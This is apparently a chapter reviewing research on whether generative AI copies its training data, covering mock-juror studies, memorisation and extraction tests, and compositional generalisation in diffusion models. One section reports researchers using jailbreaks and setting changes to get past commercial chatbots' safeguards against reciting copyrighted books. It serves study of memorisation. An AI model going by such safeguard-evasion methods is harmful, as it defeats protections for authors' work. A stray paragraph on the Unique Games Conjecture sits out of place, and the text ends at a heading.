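Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied accidents instead of deliberate imitation. They taught 199 Americans how US law defines fault, then gave each of them two of four stories in which generative AI had contributed to a loss of $100,000. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks for both stories, 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story.

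In one story, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot for feedback. The company trains its model on the file, the model memorises long passages, and other users extract them and post them online. Participants blamed the AI system in 39.6 per cent of their answers to this story, and in 37.1 per cent of answers to a story in which an AI agent deletes a shop's records, which involves no copying. They blamed it in only 15.6 and 9.5 per cent of answers to two stories in which the company played no part in causing the harm. This suggests that causation mattered more to participants than copying did, although the stories differed in many other ways.

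The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had initially divided the fault for the leaked novel the same way, with 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. One of them moved all 15 points to the company. Another spread them in proportion to the existing shares. The third raised the author's share to 25 per cent and the editor's to 45, and reduced the company's to 30. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim, the user or both ended up with a larger share. In 27 per cent, the increase was larger than a proportional split would have given.

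Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that a victim should be able to collect the full award from any careless company or user who contributed to the harm. This would help when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but it would not help the author with the extra 15 points in the third participant's answer, because a victim's own fault still reduces the award.

### Does the copying belief cause the penalty?

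AI involvement might change findings of infringement. Avery and Schuster describe an earlier experiment in which Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) told some participants that the maker of one picture had copied the other, and told the rest that the maker had never seen it. Those told about the copying rated the same two pictures as more similar, probably because they looked for signs of copying. If many people assume that AI copies, the words "AI art generator" might have the same effect.

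Avery and Schuster's wording does not rule this out. Both groups read that the creator's "knowledge base" included Cassatt's paintings, a phrase that suggests education when applied to a designer but a collection of stored files when applied to a machine. Someone who thinks that chatbots look up their answers, as many people did in the Searchlight poll, could easily have imagined the generator opening Cassatt's pictures. Avery and Schuster did not ask participants how they thought the generator worked.

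Other evidence suggests a moral reaction. If participants had searched the AI picture for copied parts, their ratings of plain resemblance should have risen too. Those ratings differed by only 0.29 points, which was not statistically significant, whereas agreement that the works were "substantially similar" differed by 0.72. The instructions had just linked that phrase to infringement. Participants may have seen roughly the same likeness but been more willing to penalise it in the AI picture.

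Respect for human effort could explain that. In another experiment by Balganesh and colleagues, participants who all knew that the second artist had copied found more substantial similarity when the original had taken two months to make rather than ten minutes. The researchers attributed this to people finding the copying more offensive and reasoning their way to a verdict that punished it. Effort also produced the widest gap in Avery and Schuster's results, at 1.13 points.

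Dislike of AI work is another possible explanation. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Berg, Raj and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. Statistically, the loss of perceived authenticity accounted for the effect. Michigan Ross, the business school, notes that the penalty might fade or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

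The designer in Avery and Schuster's story may also have affected the results. Participants who thought someone had done wrong could blame the designer instead of the company, but in the AI version the company was the only person or organisation to blame. This would affect answers about suing and liability more than answers about similarity.

On balance, dislike of AI and regard for effort explain more of the evidence than the copying belief does, mainly because the penalty also appears in patent cases. The belief could still add to the penalty in copyright cases. It could also be one reason people consider AI images unfair, in which case the fairness ratings and the belief are not really rival explanations. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* describes the cause as unclear and reports that Avery suspects many reasons.

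### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have given mock jurors different explanations of how a generator works. Such an experiment could reuse Avery and Schuster's pictures and legal instructions and divide participants into five groups. One group would read about a human designer, and another about an AI generator with no explanation of how it works. Each of the other three would be told either that the generator joins pieces of stored pictures, that it learns as an art student does, or that it uses weights adjusted in training and occasionally reproduces a training picture. Every group should be told that the designer or generator had encountered Cassatt's paintings, in words that do not suggest the paintings were stored as files.

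If the copying belief causes the penalty, the accurate explanation should bring verdicts closer to those in the designer group. The collage explanation should change little, because most people would already assume it. If dislike of AI or regard for effort is the cause, the penalty should be about the same whichever explanation people read. A further variation could describe the user as working on the picture for either a minute or a week, to separate regard for effort from dislike of AI.

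The researchers would have to check that each explanation had worked, for instance by asking whether a particular part of the picture came from an existing one. Short lessons about language models have failed to improve people's understanding before. Asking jurors why they reached their verdicts would not be enough. When Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how their percentages would affect the compensation, a few changed them enough to move a party across a legal threshold. Those who explained the change usually gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

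The experiment would also need around 2,000 people across its five groups, five times as many as Avery and Schuster had in July 2023. Detecting a penalty as big as theirs takes about 100 people per group, but detecting that an explanation halves the penalty takes about 400.

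## Tests of copying: how much training data models reproduce

To test how far models copy their training data, researchers have tried to extract known texts and images from trained models. They have recovered a few books almost whole, but little or nothing of most others.

### Why a long exact match is strong evidence

The usual test takes 100 tokens of text from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. A match of that length is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, which would be unusually high, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row and about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting 50.

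Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of a match matters. They tested OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training ended, which it should not have memorised. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of the passages in its training data and about 1.8 per cent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was text the model could predict without having memorised it. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only match among the newer passages was text that the model had probably seen.

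Comparing a model's performance on seen and unseen text also exposes bad tests of memorisation. A good chatbot will repeat any sentence on request, whether or not it was trained on that sentence. A less obvious case involves an earlier group of researchers, who searched for short prompts that would make a model produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and counted success as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and Swanberg's team got the same result with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

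### Image generators

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) is the best-known early study of image generators. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million images. They chose the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, expecting these to be the easiest to recover, and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Each attempt starts from different random noise, so the results for one caption should differ. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared them with the training images.

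"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 near-copies of training images found with a numerical measure of the distance between two pictures, and 13 more found by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, although these figures add up to 107. The near-copies amount to about 0.03 per cent of the images the researchers tried to recover. Most of the near-copies were photographs of recognisable people, and 35 per cent of the originals carried a notice restricting their use. Prompting the model with only the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz produced an almost exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait.

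The researchers used a strict definition of copying. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable one that did not closely match any training picture, so they did not count it. The low rate therefore does not measure how often a generator depicts a real person or a protected character in a new picture.

The researchers also tested Imagen, a larger model from Google, and recovered 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. They describe this as a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is unfair because they tried 350,000 images with Stable Diffusion, many with fewer duplicates. A better comparison is their test of the most unusual training images, in which they recovered three of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

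These figures show what someone can recover if they already know what to look for. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such attacks have relied on outside help, like known captions or access to the training set. An ordinary user has neither and may not recognise a copy when one appears.

### Books in open-weight models

Copyright disputes concern particular works, and an average rate can hide large differences between them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers chose half the books at random, and the other half included well-known books, obscure ones and works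 by authors who were suing Meta.

To measure how much of each book a model could reproduce in pieces, the researchers moved through the text ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would continue each passage exactly for 50 tokens. The table shows the share of each book covered by passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent, for three models whose developers all used Books3.

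| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 70 billion weights) | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta, 65 billion weights) | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B (12 billion weights) | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled at random from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* in pieces, compared with 5.8 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

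The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter* in one go rather than in pieces. Given the first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The researchers' software added the chapter headings but no other text from the book. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

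They checked their method on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1, and could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A long exact match is strong evidence that a passage was in the training data, but the passage may have come from somewhere other than the claimant's book.

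According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, the lawyers on both sides of the lawsuits oversimplify. Authors describe language models as giant copying machines, and developers say that models contain only statistical correlations. The lookup version of the copying belief nearly describes what Llama 3.1 70B can do with *Harry Potter*, but it is wrong about what the model can do with *Sandman Slim*.

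### Commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to their models usually add safeguards against reproducing protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried 13 books, already knowing that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of them, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.

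| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The figures are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. For example, they did not jailbreak Gemini, but they adjusted its settings after a filter against reciting copyrighted material cut off some replies. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure of 4 per cent (about 3,200 words) may reflect its safeguards more than how much it had memorised.

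Other books gave much weaker results. Most runs recovered 10 per cent of the book or less, even though the researchers had chosen titles they expected to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94 per cent of four books, two of which, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are out of copyright in the United States. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing from any model.

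Tests that count only near-exact text miss similarities in characters and plot. GPT-4.1 reproduced no long passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote new scenes with the book's characters and much of its plot. The researchers rightly did not count these scenes as extraction, but copyright can protect more than exact wording, so a low extraction rate does not mean a low risk of infringement.

A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that extra training on an author's books could make commercial models reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of another book they had already memorised. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure is invalid, and says that people considering lawsuits had asked about citing it.

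The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of a passage, had it write 100 versions of the passage, and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. Five words can match by chance, and the summaries supplied names, events and distinctive phrases. The researchers removed exact five-word overlaps with the summary, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through it. They also did not test the method on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how high the score could go without memorisation.

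One of the paper's checks supports Cooper's objection. After extra training on synthetic stories, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper described as near-zero extraction. In the main experiment, the same score would have meant the model had memorised almost a fifth of the book. Cooper accepts that extra training can bring out memorised text, and that the longest passage in the paper, about 460 words, is genuine extraction. Cooper co-wrote the studies of OLMo 2, the 200 books and the four commercial models, so the evidence on text is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

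### Why models memorise some works and not others

Duplication in the training data is the best-supported explanation for why models reproduce some images. Nasr and colleagues recovered images from Stable Diffusion mostly when the training data contained at least 100 near-copies, although their search had targeted duplicated images. Those 100 copies made up only about one in a million of the training examples. Developers can therefore reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training.

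Fame probably matters largely because it leads to duplication. People quote a popular book on many websites, and pirates post copies of it. In the study of 200 books, the seven largest models, from four different developers, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing famous quotations that appear in many places online. An obscure author is therefore less likely than J. K. Rowling to find text from their books in a model's output, even if the developer trained on both authors' work.

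Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, memorised much less than the version with 70 billion weights. Size is not the only factor, since newer Llama models memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size, although Meta had trained all of them on Books3. Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's higher rate to its size, its longer training and its smaller dataset. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might be less willing to protect developers whose training choices were known to increase memorisation substantially.

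### How much a model has room to store

Stable Diffusion is too small to contain a copy of every picture it was trained on. Its 890 million weights take up about 3.56 gigabytes if each is stored in four bytes, a common format. With 160 million training images, that is about 22 bytes per image, enough for 22 letters of plain text. An uncompressed picture at the model's resolution of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, about 35,000 times as much.

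The average may be even lower. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* cites a comment that Stable Diffusion's first-stage training set had two billion captioned pictures, which would leave less than two bytes per image. No compression method could store recognisable copies of so many different pictures in so little space, so the collage version cannot be right if it means that the generator cuts up a complete archive of its training images.

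The model could still contain pictures, because the 22-byte average does not show how the space is divided among them. The 109 images that Nasr and colleagues reported would take up about 86 megabytes uncompressed, or 2.4 per cent of the file, so they would easily fit. A developer who cites the average as proof that a model holds no copies is wrong, as is anyone who thinks it holds everything. Only extraction tests can show which pictures a model has memorised.

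### Whether a memorised work is in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a work someone can extract from a model must already be in its weights, because "there is nowhere else it could be". Many different portraits would fit the words "Ann Graham Lotz", and the prompt doesn't specify the lighting or pose, so the details of one particular photograph must come from the model. Nobody can read the photograph directly in the weights, but Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that astronomers also infer black holes from their effects without seeing them directly.

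Developers reply that a model holds only statistical patterns of its training data. On this view, the patterns either contain none of an author's expression or represent it in a form nobody can interpret. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a court filing by Anthropic as an example of this language.

The developers are right that most of what a model learns is "statistical correlations". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues agree that training captures relationships across the whole dataset and that the phrase fits. But a pattern can be specific enough to regenerate a whole book, and calling it statistical does not make it any less a copy. A compressed music file is also a set of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* reports that the Copyright Office makes a similar comparison. Cline Williams'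 *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Office would ask whether the model has "retained or memorized substantial protectable expression" from the work in dispute. This test requires examining one work at a time, as the extraction studies do.

The word "memorise" can also mislead. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, argues that comparisons between AI and the human mind influence legal reasoning without lawyers noticing. A lawyer who hears that a model has memorised a novel might think of a person who knows a poem by heart, whose brain nobody treats as an infringing copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition avoids the comparison because it depends only on whether someone can reconstruct the work from the model.

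Some memorised text is almost impossible to extract by repeated attempts alone. Cooper and Swanberg's team compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. They concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older novel, because the model gave those passages a higher probability than any original passage in the newer one. Yet only 12.3 per cent of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Other methods can sometimes recover improbable text with far less effort, so these passages may still be recoverable.

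For these passages, the dispute about what is in the weights matters least in practice and is hardest to settle. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think that a copy in the weights might still count under copyright law even if nobody has a practical way to extract it. A developer could reasonably answer that a copy no reader will ever see does an author little harm, but that argument concerns fair use or damages and does not show that the text is absent from the model.

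## Tests of recombination: what models produce that was not in their training data

Extraction tests look for outputs that match a training item, so they reveal little about outputs that match none. A model could assemble those outputs from stored pieces, as the collage version of the copying belief holds, or it could learn general features and combine them in a new way. To find out which, researchers deliberately leave certain combinations out of a model's training data.

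### Elements and combinations

Compositional generalisation means producing a combination of learned elements that never occurred together in the training data. Suppose each training picture shows one of ten objects in one of ten colours and one of ten settings, such as a green teapot on a beach. There are 1,000 possible combinations. Ten pictures can show every object, colour and setting once, which leaves 990 combinations missing. A well-chosen set of 100 pictures can show every object in every colour, every object in every setting and every colour in every setting, but 900 combinations are still missing.

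Real pictures vary in many more than three ways. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, more than the number of pictures in LAION-5B. No training set can contain more than a small fraction of what people might ask for.

Someone who sees a generated image of a green teapot on a beach may conclude that the training data included such a picture. That conclusion is safe only if the model cannot combine things it learned separately. Whether it can is hard to test on a commercial image generator, because nobody can easily check that a combination is absent from billions of pictures. Most researchers therefore use small training sets in which they control every picture.

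### Circles and triangles

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used pictures of single shapes, each a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures covering only four of these: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle. (One passage of the paper lists the last as a small blue circle, but this conflicts with the researchers' remark that red was the majority colour.) Each picture came with a three-digit code for its shape, colour and size instead of a caption, so the model could not fail by misreading a caption.

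The researchers then asked the model for the four combinations missing from its training data. Three differ from a training combination in only one feature, but a small blue triangle differs from every training combination in at least two. The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, though it drew nearly everything in red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass it could draw the nearer combinations in blue, and around the fortieth it suddenly began to produce small blue triangles. Okawa and colleagues believe this was the first perfect compositional generalisation on a vision problem, although the problem was artificial.

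The belief that models copy by looking up stored pictures cannot explain the small blue triangle, because the training data contained none. The belief that they copy by making collages explains it little better. Someone could cut a small triangle out of the large blue circle, but only if they already knew what a small triangle looked like, and no training picture showed one.

The ability appeared suddenly because a picture is correct only if every feature is right. Suppose the model gets the shape and the size each right 99 per cent of the time but the colour only 10 per cent. It will draw a small blue triangle on about 10 per cent of attempts, and when the colour improves to 99 per cent, the success rate jumps to 97 per cent. Okawa and colleagues found this pattern in their model, which was slowest to learn how to change the colour.

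They also give a simple formula. If a model has a probability *p* of acquiring each skill in any one training step, the probability that it has acquired all *n* skills after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 per cent, the model has a 64 per cent chance of having acquired a given skill after 20 steps and a 95 per cent chance after 60. For a task that needs ten skills, its chance of having acquired them all is about 1 per cent after 20 steps and 62 per cent after 60. Someone who tested the model only on the ten-skill task would see almost no success at first and then rapid progress. The formula assumes that the model acquires skills independently and never loses them, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a real model.

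The same model could also fail badly. In one test, one feature value appeared in the training data only in pictures of small triangles. When the researchers asked for circles with that value, the model drew small triangles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the model lose combinations it had already learned. The model also needed a minimum number of examples. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for it to learn to change colour, but it needed many more to learn to change shape.

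Okawa and colleagues repeated the main experiment with photographs of faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the features. Accuracy again generally rose first for the combinations closest to the training data, although it did not reach 100 per cent for all of them. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours. When asked for a panda in an unusual colour, however, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. The researchers compare their small model to a laboratory mouse, because results from it can suggest how a larger system works but cannot prove it.

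### Harder combinations

Later experiments show that recombination depends on how developers build and train a model. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of image model on faces that included non-smiling women with blond hair and smiling men with black hair. The researchers then asked both models for a non-smiling man with blond hair. The diffusion model produced a convincing face, while MaskGIT produced a badly distorted one.

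The two models differ in several ways, so the researchers changed one feature at a time. The decisive difference was that the diffusion model predicts quantities on a continuous scale, while MaskGIT chooses from a fixed list of visual tokens. Adding a continuous training goal to MaskGIT recovered some of the missing ability.

When Okawa and colleagues randomly left out one label in ten during training, their diffusion model usually failed on some new combinations. It did worst when the remaining labels were also coarse, such as "red" instead of an exact shade. Captions on the web are incomplete and coarse, so a commercial generator learns from worse labels than the researchers' model did, though from far more pictures.

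*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier experiments were too easy. Those experiments used one object at a time and drew features such as colour from a continuous range, so the training data came close to many of the supposedly missing combinations. Jeong and colleagues instead used scenes with a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, and left none, 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 possible colour pairs out of the training data. In other versions, the model had to combine a colour with a number of spheres from one to ten, or with the angle between two spheres.

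The model remained accurate on the colour pairs and angles it had seen, but was less accurate on counting. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers left more of them out of the training data and rose when they provided more pictures. Colour pairs were the easiest to recombine and angles the hardest. Errors with colour and number were usually close to the request, such as a red or blue object instead of a purple one, or one sphere too many. With more realistic objects, the model often drew a single object when asked for a pair it had never seen together.

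Jeong and colleagues conclude that current diffusion models have a fundamental limitation, but they have stronger evidence that recombination gets harder as more combinations are missing from the training data. The models they trained from scratch had about 90 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as the original Stable Diffusion, and their largest training set had 100,000 pictures. Accuracy improved with more data, so their results do not show how often the best commercial generators would fail.

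Their counting results also show that copying and generalising can be separate stages. With 2,000 training pictures, the model memorised them and drew the right number of objects almost every time. With 10,000 or 50,000, it could no longer memorise them but had not yet learned to count, and its accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy began to recover at 100,000.

### Composition after training

In the experiments above, the model receives a code or label for the combination to draw. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an already trained diffusion model can produce a new combination when shown one example of it. The training images showed handwritten digits in four colours on backgrounds of four other colours, and covered 120 of the 160 possible combinations.

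For each of the 40 missing combinations, the researchers add varying amounts of noise to an example picture. From each noisy version, they move step by step towards nearby pictures to which the model assigns higher probability. The resulting typical pictures, or prototypes, may share the example's digit but not its colours, or the reverse. The software selects the prototypes that best account for different parts of the example, combines them mathematically and uses the result to steer the model as it generates new pictures. The researchers can then use these new pictures to train a small add-on to the model.

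The scores in the table combine two measures: how many generated pictures resemble real examples of the missing combination, and how much of the variety among those examples the generated pictures cover. The real examples exclude the one that the method received. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

| Method | Digits (40 missing combinations) | Faces (23 missing combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the closest combination from training | 6.5% | 1.5% |
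| Add random variation to the example picture | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Combine prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Combine prototypes, then train an add-on | 76.3% | 24.7% |

On digits, using the closest trained combination often produced the right general appearance but the wrong digit, so a model that could only return its nearest stored category would have failed. The result for faces is much weaker, because combining prototypes scored lower than varying the example picture, and even with the extra training it scored only slightly higher.

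The method also needs that example picture, which already combines the digit, its colour and the background, so the model only has to produce varied new instances of that combination. This matters for backward inference because many commercial generators accept pictures from users. A combination in the output may have come from a user's picture, even if nothing like it was in the training data.

### Models trained on separate pictures

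Another way to test for copying is to train two models on collections with no pictures in common. If each model copies, their outputs should differ. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran this test on photographs of celebrities' faces, after removing duplicates, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They varied the number of photographs in each collection from one to 100,000 and started both models from the same random noise.

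When trained on 100 photographs or fewer, each model reproduced pictures from its own collection. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training pictures but had distorted areas. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the closest photographs in either collection. A photograph that was only in the first model's collection cannot explain why the second model produced nearly the same face. Both models must have learned what the two collections had in common, and no single photograph can have made much difference.

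*Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models* (2025) repeated the test with pictures of galaxies and also found copying when models were trained on 100 pictures. The researchers had expected galaxies to require fewer training pictures than faces, since low-resolution galaxies look simpler, but the models again needed about 100,000 to produce new images reliably.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use simple statistics to explain much of the agreement between models trained on separate halves of a collection of faces. They calculated the average face in each half and how the brightness of each pixel varied with that of the others. A formula that used only these statistics gave nearly the same picture for both halves, and the picture resembled what the trained models produced. When the researchers split the collection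 so that the halves had different statistics, the models agreed much less. The formula does not reproduce all the detail in the trained models' pictures.

The two models produce similar faces only when they receive the same random numbers. Many diffusion systems start from noise and add a little fresh noise at each step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) measured the similarity of pictures from the 2023 study's face models on a scale where 1 means a match and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.91 for pictures made with the same added noise and 0.02 for pictures made with different added noise. Two people who use such models would therefore normally get different faces. The models have learned nearly the same range of possible faces, and the random numbers determine which one appears.

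The agreement is also weaker for fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reproduced the original result but found that the two models diverged when the starting picture contained only a little noise. The last, small corrections to a picture may therefore depend on which photographs a model was trained on.

These were small models trained on small pictures of one kind of thing, and the figure of 100,000 pictures does not carry over to other models. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version produced new, fairly realistic faces. With one more layer that shrinks the picture, the network mostly reproduced training photographs, and with one fewer it produced highly distorted faces. The number of training pictures is therefore not enough to tell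 whether a model copies them. Duplicates also matter. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had removed them, whereas the images that others extracted from Stable Diffusion were mostly ones repeated many times in its training data.

### How small models build pictures from patches

In theory, a diffusion model that met its training goal perfectly would only copy its training pictures, so it is surprising that diffusion models produce anything new. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a perfect model would copy. At each step of removing noise, it would calculate how likely it is that the noisy picture came from each training picture, then move towards the training pictures in proportion to those probabilities.

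Suppose there are two training pictures of one pixel each, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel is at 0.6. When the noise is high (a standard deviation of 1), the white picture is only slightly more likely to be the source, with a probability of about 52 per cent. The probability rises to more than 99.9 per cent when the noise is low (a standard deviation of 0.1). As the software removes noise, the pixel moves towards white, which makes white more likely still, until it exactly matches the white picture. The same happens with larger pictures and larger training sets.

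Kamb and Ganguli argue that two design limits keep simple image models from just copying their training pictures. The models are convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from a small surrounding area and apply the same calculation everywhere in the picture. One corner can therefore come to resemble a patch of one training picture while another corner comes to resemble a patch of a different one. The result is a mosaic in which each small area resembles some training patch, although the whole may not resemble any training picture.

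The theory's simplest example uses two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and the three-by-three-pixel area around each pixel. The theory allows any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the colour of most of the nine pixels in its area. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. Dividing a picture 32 pixels wide into 16 two-pixel columns and colouring each one black or white gives 65,536 valid pictures, all of them new except the two training pictures.

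The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli used the formula to predict the picture a trained network would produce from a given sample of noise, then compared the prediction with the network's actual output. They tested digits, clothes, small photographs of objects and faces. The typical score was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They had adjusted the patch size to match each network but had not otherwise fitted the formula to its outputs.

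The theory also explains familiar errors such as trousers with three legs. Patches are large at the start of generation but less than about five pixels across near the end, when the network settles the details. Distant parts of a picture then develop independently, which can produce these errors. The formula predicted them in the same pictures where the networks made them.

This is the best evidence for the collage version of the copying belief. In the theory, each pixel in a finished picture has the same value as the pixel at the centre of the closest training patch. "A mosaic of its training pictures" is therefore a fairly accurate description of what a small convolutional model produces.

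Kamb and Ganguli's theory supports much less than most people mean by a collage. The participant in the Finnish survey who imagined a photographed cat replacing a vase had much larger pieces in mind. The final patches in the theory are a few pixels across, too small to contain a cat, and a patch of plain background or smooth skin might match thousands of photographs equally well, leaving it with no identifiable source. The theory's formula also needs the whole training set, while the trained network stores no patches and produces nearly the same result from its weights alone.

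The theory fits larger systems less well. Commercial image generators generally use attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. When Kamb and Ganguli tested a small model with attention, the typical score fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that could only copy whole training pictures. In many cases the model seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object on a smoother background. The patch theory therefore describes part of what a model with attention does, and researchers have not shown how much of it holds for large generators that work from written descriptions. In November 2026, *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* extended the approach to models that work with discrete values but left out attention.

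Researchers also disagree about why the patches matter. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* independently builds a formula from local patches and finds that it resembles the networks' outputs more closely than earlier methods did. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute the reliance on nearby pixels to the pictures, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, rather than to the design of convolutional networks. Levine and Weiss think neither explanation is sufficient, because their networks all had the same training pictures, yet some copied and others did not. They also found that restricting a simpler kind of model to patches did not by itself produce good new pictures.

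### New combinations in text

Like MaskGIT, language models choose their output from a fixed list of tokens, and Farid and colleagues report preliminary evidence that this makes recombination harder for them too. Even so, they can write passages that do not appear in the work they draw on. When researchers tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, it reproduced no long passage but wrote new scenes with the book's characters. The researchers checked for passages from the book, so some of the wording could still have come from elsewhere, such as fan fiction.

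The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems whose best answer takes too long to find, so people settle for an approximate one. An example is placing as few cameras as possible at street corners so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice as many cameras as necessary. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a noticeably better result is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

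### What an output reveals about the training data

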